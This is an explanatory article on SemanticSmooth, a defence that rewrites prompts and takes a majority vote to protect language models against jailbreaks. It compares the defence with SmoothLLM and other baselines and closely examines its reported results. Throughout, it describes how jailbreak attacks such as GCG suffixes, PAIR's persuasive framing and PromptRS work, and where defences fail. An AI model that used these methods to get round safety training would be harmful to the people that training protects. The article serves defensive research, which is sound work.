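# SemanticSmooth: defending language models against jailbreaks by rewriting the prompt and voting on the answers

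## The problem SemanticSmooth was built to solve

SemanticSmooth defends large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. It makes several reworded copies of each prompt, has the model answer every copy, and refuses if most of the answers are refusals. Ji, Hou and colleagues introduced it in a February 2024 preprint, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, and published a short conference paper with the same title and new experiments in 2025.

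Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud, and the models mostly refuse when a user asks plainly. They refuse less reliably when the user changes how the request reads. People first found such changes by hand, and by 2023 researchers had automated the search.

### Kinds of jailbreak

A token-level attack adds an optimised string, often gibberish, to a harmful request. The best-known example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG uses a model's gradients to find a suffix that makes an agreeing answer likely. Suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial models, with success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude.

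A prompt-level attack, also called a semantic attack, is written in fluent language and works through framing or persuasion, such as a fictional setting or an appeal to authority. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model drafts such prompts and revises them based on the target's answers. PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries, while a standard GCG run takes about 256,000.

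*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes PromptRS, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix and improves the suffix by making random changes, without using gradients. Because the template is fluent and the suffix is optimised, PromptRS doesn't fit neatly into either class.

Gibberish prompts are easier to filter out than fluent ones. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects improbable text. It caught practically every GCG prompt, but it also rejected roughly one harmless prompt in ten. A PAIR prompt reads like ordinary English, so this kind of filter doesn't catch it.

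### How researchers score attacks and defences

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer. A lower ASR means the defence is working better. An attack that works on 10 requests out of 50 has an ASR of 20%.

A judge decides which answers count as jailbreaks by labeling each one as a refusal or as compliance. The simplest judges look for stock phrases of apology, while others use a second language model. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and answers, then compared six judges with the majority view. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A phrase-matching rule agreed 80% of the time and mislabeled 23% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier that the team chose for its low rate of false alarms, missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.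 Because judges differ this much, small gaps between success rates mean little when the papers used different judges.

Helpfulness is how well the defended model does on harmless tasks. Ji and colleagues call this nominal performance. Any report of an attack success rate (ASR) should also include helpfulness, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero but is useless.

It also matters which model the attack was made against. A transfer attack is a jailbreak made against the undefended model and then tried on the defended one. (Zou and colleagues use "transfer" differently, for suffixes that carry over from one model to another.) An adaptive attack is developed directly against the defended model, so the attacker can adjust to whatever the defence does. The field agrees that adaptive attacks are the harder test. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify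 Smoothing* (2026), a later paper on a rival smoothing method, treats them as the more rigorous evaluation. They are also harder to run. GCG needs gradients, which do not pass through a step that rewrites text, though PAIR avoids this problem because it needs only the defended model's answers.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing means running a model on several altered copies of an input and combining the results. The idea came to language models from computer vision, where classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to see.

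Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much protection random noise gives against this. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to "drown out" its effect. The result is a guarantee. Suppose that under noise of strength $\sigma$ the classifier gives its favourite label with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than

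$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $R$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. For scale, a distance of 1.0 would let the attacker change a single pixel by its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

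More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify, and every later smoothing defence has faced some version of this trade-off. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1.0$.

Applying smoothing to text requires two adjustments. A defender can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence, so they have to choose some other random change. And a chat model almost never gives the same answer twice, so there is no most common answer to return. A judge solves the second problem by giving each answer one of two labels, which the defender can count.

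### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) made both adjustments. The defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each, by inserting extra characters, swapping scattered characters for random ones, or overwriting one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer, and the user receives a randomly chosen answer from those with the majority label.

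This works on GCG because the optimised suffixes are brittle. The search selects tokens for their effect in one exact sequence, and changing a character produces tokens the search never tested. The defence does not need to locate the suffix. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters in the suffix. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and less than 1% of the time with character swaps and more than six copies.

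The vote is there because an occasional copy survives. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the whole defence holds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, ten copies raise the protection from 80% to more than 99%. But if an attack usually survives typos and $\alpha$ is only 0.3, ten copies lower the protection from 30% to about 15%. Voting amplifies whatever a single alteration tends to do, so the defense depends mostly on choosing an alteration that breaks the attack more often than not.

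Character noise is less effective against fluent attacks. A PAIR prompt relies on its story or argument, which a model can still follow through many misspellings. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by a factor of two on Vicuna and GPT-4, a much smaller reduction than it achieves against GCG.

The formal guarantee is also limited to suffix attacks. To derive $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) loosens this assumption by allowing a small fraction of the altered suffixes to keep working, which is surely more realistic, but its analysis still covers only suffixes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, points out that there is no certificate for an attack that does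 not meet the assumption, and the user gets whatever protection the bare model provides.

The defence also scrambles harmless prompts, which makes models worse at answering them. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Scores for following instructions dropped steadily as $q$ rose. At high settings, the models often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak, so too much noise can raise the measured attack success rate as well as lower scores on harmless prompts.

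### The five defences in the comparison

Ji and colleagues measure SemanticSmooth against five earlier defences, SmoothLLM among them:

- LLMFilter is their name for the method of Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, who have a second model instance read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Ji and colleagues describe it that way in their main text, but according to their appendix they ran the filter on the user's prompt.
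- Erase-and-Check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, deletes tokens, runs a safety filter on each remaining piece, and rejects the whole prompt if the filter flags any piece. If the filter recognises the bare request, no added suffix up to the chosen length can hide it.
- ParaphraseDefense, which Jain and colleagues proposed, has another model rewrite the prompt once, in the hope that the optimised string will not survive. They warn that rewriting can also make the answers worse.
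- InContextDefense, from Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, places examples of refused harmful requests ahead of the user's prompt. The comparison uses two examples.
- SmoothLLM runs with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed, and the results cover all three kinds of character change.

SemanticSmooth borrows from two of these. ParaphraseDefense already rewrites the prompt, and SmoothLLM already takes a vote.

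### The gap, the authors and the two versions

Ji and colleagues claimed that no existing defence both resisted semantic attacks and avoided a poor trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. SmoothLLM's own results support this claim. SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its random character changes with seven kinds of rewriting that preserve meaning, from correcting spelling to summarising. A small trained network chooses among them.

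The hope is that rewriting a prompt will remove the disguise without changing the request. A safety-trained model is already trained to refuse an undisguised harmful request, and a harmless request still makes sense when reworded. It is less obvious that this should work on fluent attacks, because a faithful paraphrase of a persuasive story is still a persuasive story. Because the answers are put to a vote, rewriting would make matters worse if most copies kept the disguise.

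The idea came out of the same group as SmoothLLM. Alexander Robey, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Eric Wong, all then at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote SmoothLLM, with Robey as lead author, and also co-wrote PAIR. Robey shares first authorship of SemanticSmooth with Jiabao Ji and Bairu Hou of the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Shiyu Chang also worked. Yang Zhang was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The team's comparison therefore included an attack (PAIR) and a rival defence (SmoothLLM) that some of its own members had built. This is a good reason to expect that the team used both competently, but also a reason to want tests by other people.

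The preprint and the conference paper differ in their claims and their tests. In the 2024 preprint, Ji and colleagues claimed "state-of-the-art robustness" against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. They used 50 harmful requests and measured helpfulness on two sets of instructions. The later version, published as a short paper in the proceedings of the December 2025 IJCNLP-AACL meeting in Mumbai, claims "strong robustness". It replaces the AutoDAN results with results for PromptRS and two collections of hand-written jailbreaks, DAN and StrongReject. It also adds 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection and two question-answering tests, PiQA and OpenBookQA. The appendix still explains why GPT-3.5 has no AutoDAN result, though the table beside the explanation has no AutoDAN column.

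Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) similarly softened the abstract for SmoothLLM. An earlier version said the method "sets the state-of-the-art", while the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* described "improved robustness".

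## Running the defence step by step

SemanticSmooth works from outside the model. Whoever runs it only has to send the model text and read the replies, so it can protect a closed commercial model as well as an open one. Ji and colleagues make ten copies of each prompt ($N = 10$) and proceed as follows:

1. Draw one of the seven transformations at random for each copy.
2. Send the protected model the instruction for that transformation, followed by the user's prompt, and collect its rewrite.
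3. Have the same model answer each rewrite separately.
4. Have a judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, label each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
5. Take the majority label.
6. Return one answer, picked at random from those with that label.

The defence takes 30 model calls (ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements), compared with one for an undefended model. The rewriting calls are new compared with SmoothLLM, which alters characters without calling a model.

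The protected model rewrites its own prompts, so the defence needs no separate paraphraser, but it does need an outside model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to judge the answers. A team running an open model on its own hardware would therefore have to send every answer to OpenAI or replace GPT-3.5-turbo with a local judge.

The judge also needs a suitable instruction. Ji and colleagues print only the one they used to score attacks, which has the judge rate each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 10 (an answer that fully violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines). A good answer to a harmless question is not a refusal and violates nothing, so it is unclear what score it should get. Anyone rebuilding the defence would do better to ask the judge whether the model refused.

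When the majority complies, the user gets an answer to one of the rewrites, not to the prompt they typed. If that rewrite lost part of a harmless request, the vote does not restore it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reuses the same seven transformations but has the model answer the original question once the vote accepts it. This is better for harmless requests, but a jailbreak that passes the vote then reaches the model in its original wording.

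### The seven transformations

Ji and colleagues illustrate the transformations on a harmless request for a detailed review of the film *The Social Network*, written in English and entirely in lower case. Vicuna-13B produced these rewrites:

| Transformation | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SpellCheck | Correct spelling and grammar | Almost unchanged, but "English" lost its capital |
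| VerbTense | Put all verbs in the past tense | "Wrote a detailed review of the movie", with the rest unchanged |
| Synonym | Replace nouns and verbs with synonyms | "Compose a comprehensive critique of the film" |
| Translate | Translate into French | A French request that still asks for an answer in English |
| Format | Lay the prompt out as a markdown document | One heading for the task and another for the requirements |
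| Paraphrase | Restate each sentence in other words | A "comprehensive critique", "without using any capital letters" |
| Summarize | Shorten the prompt but keep its intent | One sentence, without the requirement to write in English |

All seven rewrites keep the lower-case rule, though SpellCheck introduced a mistake and VerbTense turned a request into a statement.

The transformations differ more on a second harmless prompt, which asks for a poem that has four sections with specified labels and ends with an exact phrase. SpellCheck and VerbTense barely changed the request. Synonym reworded the closing phrase, so the poem ended on the wrong line, while Summarize and Format dropped the section labels. Light edits are safer for harmless prompts, especially those with exact requirements.

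Attacks need heavier transformations. Ji and colleagues expect SpellCheck to work on GCG, since correcting a gibberish suffix changes most of it. They expect VerbTense to work less well because the suffix contains few recognisable verbs. For a PAIR prompt, which has few spelling errors to correct, they suggest Summarize, since a summary may leave out the fictional setting.

A rewrite may also keep the jailbreak's fictional setting. In one of the paper's examples, a PAIR prompt casts the model as a character in a world where crime is legal. Summarize cut the prompt from five sentences to two and dropped the claim about legality, but it kept the fictional character and the demand that the answer open with agreement. This is consistent with the Summarize instruction, which tells the model to write a summary that retains the original intent. None of the seven instructions tells the model to look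 for a jailbreak or remove one, so if a rewrite removes the disguise, it does so as a side effect.

If the protected model is also the rewriter, it may act on the prompt instead of rewriting it. Ji and colleagues had to adapt their instructions for Llama 2, telling it to ignore the content of the prompt or not to answer it. They also stopped wrapping the prompt in JSON, a structured data format, because Llama 2 sometimes copied the whole JSON object back.

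### What the vote adds

Let $\alpha$ again be the chance that the model refuses one rewritten copy of a given prompt. With ten copies, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution:

| Chance that one copy gets a refusal | Six or more refusals | Exactly five | Five or more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

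As with SmoothLLM, voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely overall. This also helps harmless prompts. If the model wrongly refuses each copy 10% of the time, it refuses six or more of the ten copies only about 0.01% of the time.

Ji and colleagues define the outcome as the "mode" of the ten labels, but a five-to-five split has two modes, and they do not say how to break the tie. This matters most for borderline prompts, since at $\alpha = 0.5$ about a quarter of all votes are ties. The formula for SmoothLLM counts a tie as a successful defence, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* accepts a prompt only if more than half of the answers comply. An odd number of copies would prevent ties.

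The table assumes that the copies are independent. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because each copy gets its own random transformation, rewrite and answer. But $\alpha$ differs between prompts, and using its average in the formula gives the wrong result. Suppose the model refuses every copy of half the attacks and, on average, 40% of the copies of the other half. The average $\alpha$ is 0.7, yet six or more copies get a refusal in only 58% of cases, not 85%, because voting pushes the refusal rate for the harder half below 40%.

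*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* also offers a general theorem about smoothing. The defence holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

For ten copies and 95% protection, the bound requires $\alpha$ of about 0.89. This is quite loose at this size, though the paper describes the bound as tight. If ties count as refusals, as they do in the theorem, $\alpha = 0.7$ is enough. The theorem takes $\alpha$ as given, and the hard part is choosing rewrites that make it large.

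### Choosing the transformations

Ji and colleagues compare three ways to choose the transformation for each copy of the prompt. The simplest uses the same transformation for all ten copies, which still vary a little because the model samples its words at random. The second, Uniform-Ensemble, gives each of the seven transformations an equal chance. The third, Policy-Ensemble, trains a small network to set the probabilities based on the prompt.

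The paper's examples show why an equal mix can fail. For one GCG prompt, Vicuna refused six of the seven rewrites, complying only with the Synonym version. For a PAIR prompt with a detective story, it refused only the Format and Summarize versions. If each transformation always had the effect shown, uniform sampling would produce six or more refusals among the ten copies 99% of the time for the GCG prompt, but only 4% of the time for the PAIR prompt. If the network gave Format and Summarize a combined weight of 80%, the PAIR figure would rise to 97%. Two examples are too few to establish how attacks behave in general.

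The learned policy consists of a pre-trained sentence encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a linear layer that turns those numbers into seven probabilities. Training looks for the settings that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_a,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x')}\big[-\mathrm{JUDGE}(F(T(x')))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_b,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\mathrm{CORRECT}(F(T(x)))\big].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

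- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities it gives the seven transformations when it reads prompt $x$.
- $x'$ is a jailbreak prompt from the collection of attacks $p_a$, and $x$ is a harmless prompt from the collection $p_b$.
- $T$ is the transformation drawn, $T(x)$ the rewritten prompt, and $F(T(x))$ the protected model's answer to it.
- JUDGE is $1$ if the answer complies and $-1$ if it refuses. The minus sign in front makes a refusal of an attack worth $+1$.
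- CORRECT is $1$ if the answer to a harmless prompt is right and $-1$ if it is wrong.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and transformations.

The first term rewards refusing attacks, the second rewards answering harmless prompts correctly, and the two have equal weight. The rewriting step is not differentiable, so Ji and colleagues use policy gradient methods to try out transformations and raise the probability of those that earn more reward.

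The reward depends on one rewrite at a time, not on the vote, which saves a lot of computation but trains the network for a slightly different goal. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 earns as much reward as raising it from 0.4 to 0.6. In the full defence, however, the first change raises the chance of six or more refusals from about 1% to 17%, while the second raises it from 17% to 63%. A reward based on the vote would give more weight to prompts with $\alpha$ near the middle of its range.

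The training set has only 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow, a set of harmless instructions whose requirements a program can check. None of these prompts appears in the evaluation, although it uses the same two attacks and instruction set. The reward depends on how a particular model answers, so the policy is specific to that model. The team's code repository, UCSB-NLP-Chang's *SemanticSmooth*, has a separate training script that takes the name of the target model.

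Ji and colleagues report what the policy learned only in the preprint. On Vicuna, it favoured Summarize and Format for attacks, and SpellCheck and VerbTense for harmless prompts. It showed the same preferences on AutoDAN attacks and on AlpacaEval, another set of harmless instructions, neither of which was in the training data. The choice of transformations for attacks differs from the team's own reasoning about GCG, for which they had suggested SpellCheck.

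In effect, the policy is a soft attack detector that rewrites suspicious prompts more heavily instead of blocking them. But if the policy treats a jailbreak as an ordinary instruction, it will mostly apply SpellCheck and VerbTense, which would leave a fluent attack nearly intact.

### A simplified version in PandaGuard

PandaGuard, a toolkit for testing jailbreaks and defences, includes a re-implementation of SemanticSmooth that differs from the published method (Floyed, 2024, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*). This version has no learned policy and leaves out Format, one of the two transformations that the policy favours for attacks. It makes three copies by default, so a 70% chance of refusal per copy gives 78% protection. The user can choose a separate model as the rewriter. If the rewriter replies with a plain refusal instead of the expected JSON, a slicing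 error leaves only the last character of the reply, which the code sends to the protected model as the new prompt.

Floyed also replaces the model judge with a list of phrases. Any answer containing "I cannot", "I do not" or "Hello!" counts as a refusal.

The code that picks a random transformation has a bug. It draws a transformation for the first copy and then overwrites the "random" setting with the result, so all later copies, and all later prompts in the same session, get that same transformation. A test that runs this code with its default settings therefore measures one arbitrary transformation and provides little evidence about Uniform-Ensemble or Policy-Ensemble.

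### What rewriting does to GCG suffixes

When a model rewrites a GCG prompt, it often turns the gibberish suffix into meaningful text. In one example, the suffix contained fragments of words about laughter and mathematics. Vicuna paraphrased the prompt as a request for the same harmful instructions, with mathematical concepts as a "humorous approach". When it answered the original prompt, it also promised mathematics and humour. Ji and colleagues ran a small study to test whether the rewrites reveal how the model interprets the suffixes.

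They first had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 successful GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. In 83 of them, the suffix had become a recognisable strategy of the kind found in human-written jailbreaks:

| What the suffix became | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A request for a particular output format | 25 |
| A request for code or a coding style | 23 |
| A change of tone | 17 |
| Role-play | 10 |
| A change of language | 8 |
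| Nothing (the paraphrase dropped the suffix) | 17 |

The rewritten prompts also read more naturally. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 8.29 for the GCG prompts and between 3.01 and 5.21 after rewriting, a fall of 37% to 64%. Ji and colleagues report a fall of at least 41%, but their own figure for Synonym gives 37%.

Next they recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater saw Vicuna's answer to a GCG prompt and rewrites of the same harmful request with different suffixes. The rater had to pick the rewrite that matched the answer. Raters chose correctly 62% of the time for SpellCheck, 68% for Summarize and 74% for Paraphrase.

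It is hard to tell how impressive this is because the number of options is unclear. Ji and colleagues write that raters chose between two candidates, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the worked examples in the raters' instructions have three and four candidates, which would lower that to 33% or 25%. They also don't report the number of judgements. If there were about 100 for each transformation, even 62% would be somewhat better than guessing between two candidates.

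The study shows that the model picks up some content from the gibberish. It is weaker evidence for the preprint's further claim that GCG suffixes "share the same jailbreak strategies as other attacks". Both the paraphrase and the answer could simply repeat words visible in the suffix, such as a fragment of "mathematics", while something else about the exact string causes the jailbreak. The team's own tests of the defence give a reason to suspect this. If the readable strategy caused the jailbreak, the paraphrase should usually succeed too, but Vicuna refused most such paraphrases.

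The harmful request usually survives the rewriting. In the paraphrases published by Ji and colleagues, Vicuna tidied up or removed the suffix but kept the harmful request. SemanticSmooth then relies on the model to refuse the plain request, so rewording does little to protect a model that would have answered it anyway. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the method "heavily relies on the targeted LLM itself", though the conference version omits "heavily". Fluent attacks are even harder to defend against, and *Breaking the Assumptions* predicts that all the rewritten copies of such a prompt will keep the harmful intent.

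## Checking the claim of robustness at little cost in helpfulness

Ji and colleagues claim that SemanticSmooth blocks most jailbreaks while keeping answers to harmless prompts nearly as good as before. Their figures support this well for Vicuna. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the loss in helpfulness is larger, and on some measures a simpler defence does as well or better.

### The December 2025 test

The conference paper covers three models from 2023: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. For GCG, PAIR and PromptRS, the team generated jailbreaks for 150 harmful requests, 50 from the AdvBench collection and 100 from JailbreakBench. They also used the two collections of hand-written jailbreaks, DAN and StrongReject, with 50 prompts each.

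All the attack results below are for transfer attacks. GCG can't have run directly against undefended GPT-3.5, because it needs the model's gradients, which OpenAI doesn't release. The paper has a GCG result for GPT-3.5 but no explanation of where the suffixes came from.

Four benchmarks measure helpfulness:

- InstructionFollow has 541 instructions, and the score is the percentage of answers that meet the stated requirements.
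- AlpacaEval is a sample of 200 general instructions. The score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.
- OpenBookQA has 500 questions that need common knowledge and several steps of reasoning.
- PiQA, the test of everyday physical reasoning, supplies another 500 questions.

These are the main results for Vicuna, in percent. Lower is better for the three attacks, and higher is better for the three benchmarks.

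| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PromptRS | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval | PiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| SmoothLLM-Swap | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 18.7 | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| Erase-and-Check | 1.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 22.9 | 62.8 | 28.6 |
| Summarize alone | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 29.1 | 63.1 | 58.4 |
| Uniform-Ensemble | 8.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 30.7 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
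| Policy-Ensemble | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 44.2 | 84.4 | 67.4 |

With the learned policy, SemanticSmooth cuts the success rate of GCG attacks from 97.3% to 4.0% and of PAIR attacks from 93.7% to 22.0%, while the AlpacaEval score falls by only 2.5 points. Erase-and-Check stops more attacks but lowers the AlpacaEval score by 24 points. SmoothLLM-Swap lowers it by 28 points, and half of the PAIR prompts still succeed.

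With 150 requests, the 95% margin of error on PAIR's 22.0% is about seven points either way. The margin for the 200 AlpacaEval prompts is about five points, so the true loss in helpfulness could be zero or several points. Some of the percentages, such as 93.7%, also don't match a whole number of requests out of 150. The team may have averaged several runs, but doesn't say so.

### How much the learned policy matters

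Rewriting and voting alone do not produce this result. Uniform-Ensemble uses the same seven transformations and the same vote, yet it lets through 46.7% of PAIR prompts, about as many as SmoothLLM-Swap, and scores only 68.2% on AlpacaEval. Both figures are close to the averages for the seven transformations used one at a time (44.7% and 71.6%).

No single transformation does well on both robustness and helpfulness. Summarize stops nearly as many PAIR prompts as the policy (the 4.7-point difference is within the margin of error), but its AlpacaEval score is 63.1%. SpellCheck keeps AlpacaEval at 81.9% but lets through 56.7% of PAIR prompts. The policy gets most of the benefit of both by rewriting attacks heavily and harmless prompts lightly. Its main advantage over Summarize is therefore helpfulness, which depends on the network recognising which prompts are harmless.

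The pattern is similar on the other two models. On Llama 2, replacing uniform sampling with the policy lowers PAIR's success rate from 47.3% to 27.3% and raises the AlpacaEval score from 62.3% to 81.9%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate falls from 30.7% to 6.7% and the AlpacaEval score rises from 81.4% to 87.3%. A team that doesn't train the policy should expect the results for uniform sampling.

### How defences spoil harmless answers

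Ji and colleagues illustrate the losses with the harmless poem request described earlier, which has to end with the exact words "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" Undefended Vicuna manages this. The baseline defences mostly don't:

- Erase-and-Check labels the request harmful and refuses it.
- ParaphraseDefense changes the required words to a question about receiving a refund, and the finished poem ends on another line altogether.
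- All three kinds of SmoothLLM noise lose the required ending. The patch version overwrites the opening words, including the instruction to write a poem.
- InContextDefense leaves the request intact, but Vicuna still writes a different last line after reading the two examples of refusals.

LLMFilter lets the request through, and the result is a proper poem. SemanticSmooth's Paraphrase transformation also keeps the required words, but ParaphraseDefense loses them. These two paraphrasing methods use different rewriters (Vicuna and GPT-3.5), so a single example can't show that either is generally safer.

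Refusals are the easiest of these losses to count. Erase-and-Check runs 20 checks on each prompt and LLMFilter only one, so Erase-and-Check has more chances to raise a false alarm. The table lists their false-positive rates (the percentage of harmless prompts they refuse) and the points lost on each benchmark. The GPT-3.5 rows come from Ji and colleagues' preprint, because the conference paper leaves out that model's false-positive rates.

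| Defence and model | InstructionFollow: refused | InstructionFollow: points lost | AlpacaEval: refused | AlpacaEval: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMFilter, Vicuna | 10.9% | 18.1 | 12.3% | 18.5 |
| LLMFilter, Llama 2 | 20.7% | 21.2 | 25.1% | 27.7 |
| LLMFilter, GPT-3.5 | 2.2% | 5.0 | 3.8% | 7.9 |
| Erase-and-Check, Vicuna | 17.5% | 23.9 | 20.4% | 24.1 |
| Erase-and-Check, Llama 2 | 25.2% | 24.7 | 27.3% | 34.0 |
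| Erase-and-Check, GPT-3.5 | 3.1% | 12.7 | 4.0% | 10.9 |

The reported false-positive rates don't account for the drops in score. When a filter lets a prompt through, the model answers the original prompt, so the filter can lower the score only by refusing. If it refuses 17.5% of the prompts, the score can fall by at most 17.5 points, and only if the model would have got every one of them right. Yet in 11 of the 12 comparisons, the score fell by more than the false-positive rate allows. Random variation between runs might explain the small excesses but probably not the large ones. Either the reported false-positive rates are too low or the tables overstate how much these two defences hurt helpfulness. SemanticSmooth would keep a clear lead on Vicuna either way, because refusing 20.4% of AlpacaEval prompts would leave Erase-and-Check with at least 66.5%, still far below SemanticSmooth's 84.4%.

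The question-answering scores also need careful reading. PiQA offers two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. SmoothLLM-Swap's 25.6% and Erase-and-Check's 28.6% are so far below this that the model must often have given no usable answer. Undefended Llama 2 scores only 54.2% here, but Robey and colleagues measured 76.7% in their own tests of SmoothLLM, so the two teams presumably ran or marked the benchmark differently.

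The team did not report a false-positive rate for SemanticSmooth itself. The benchmarks contain mostly ordinary tasks, but a safety defence is most likely to go wrong on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how a poison works. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on topics similar to its harmful ones, but the team used only the harmful half.

### The authors' wording and their own tables

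Ji and colleagues write that Policy-Ensemble achieves the highest helpfulness scores "across all three LLMs". It does so in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On GPT-3.5, InContextDefense scores higher on AlpacaEval (90.7% against 87.3%) and LLMFilter scores slightly higher on OpenBookQA (83.3% against 82.5%). On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth's VerbTense transformation scores higher than Policy-Ensemble on OpenBookQA (76.2% against 74.8%).

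The paper also names Erase-and-Check as the only baseline that resists attacks better, but other baselines do so in some cases. SmoothLLM-Swap does better against GCG on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, though only by one to three points, and LLMFilter does slightly better against DAN on GPT-3.5. The results for PAIR on Llama 2 matter most, because PAIR is a fluent attack and resistance to such attacks is SemanticSmooth's main selling point. There, 14.7% of attacks succeed against LLMFilter and 17.3% against InContextDefense, compared with 27.3% against the policy. However, both defenses reduce helpfulness much more, with AlpacaEval scores of 62.7% and 16.2% on that model, compared with 81.9% for the policy.

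Llama 2 is also the model for which "almost as good as the original" is hardest to defend. Its InstructionFollow score drops from 44.7% to 31.1%, a loss of nearly a third. AlpacaEval drops by 8.5 points and OpenBookQA by 7.8. The team acknowledges the larger loss and attributes it to Llama 2 being worse at following the rewriting instructions. This is plausible, because if a rewrite omits a requirement, the answer will be wrong even if the model follows the rewrite perfectly.

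On GPT-3.5, most of the advantage over Erase-and-Check disappears. These are the policy's leads in percentage points:

| Model | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval | OpenBookQA | PiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 21.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 2 | 11.1 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

On GPT-3.5, Erase-and-Check also stops more prompts than the policy in four of the five attacks. It allows 4.0% of PAIR prompts, compared with 6.7% for the policy, and none of the GCG, DAN or StrongReject prompts. The policy does better only on PromptRS, where it allows 5.3% and Erase-and-Check allows 6.0%.

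SemanticSmooth's advantage over Erase-and-Check may shrink as models improve, because Erase-and-Check depends on the model to recognise harmful text, and a better model makes fewer false alarms. The comparison on GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the test, suggests this, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend, and the team tested nothing newer.

### Overlap with the training data

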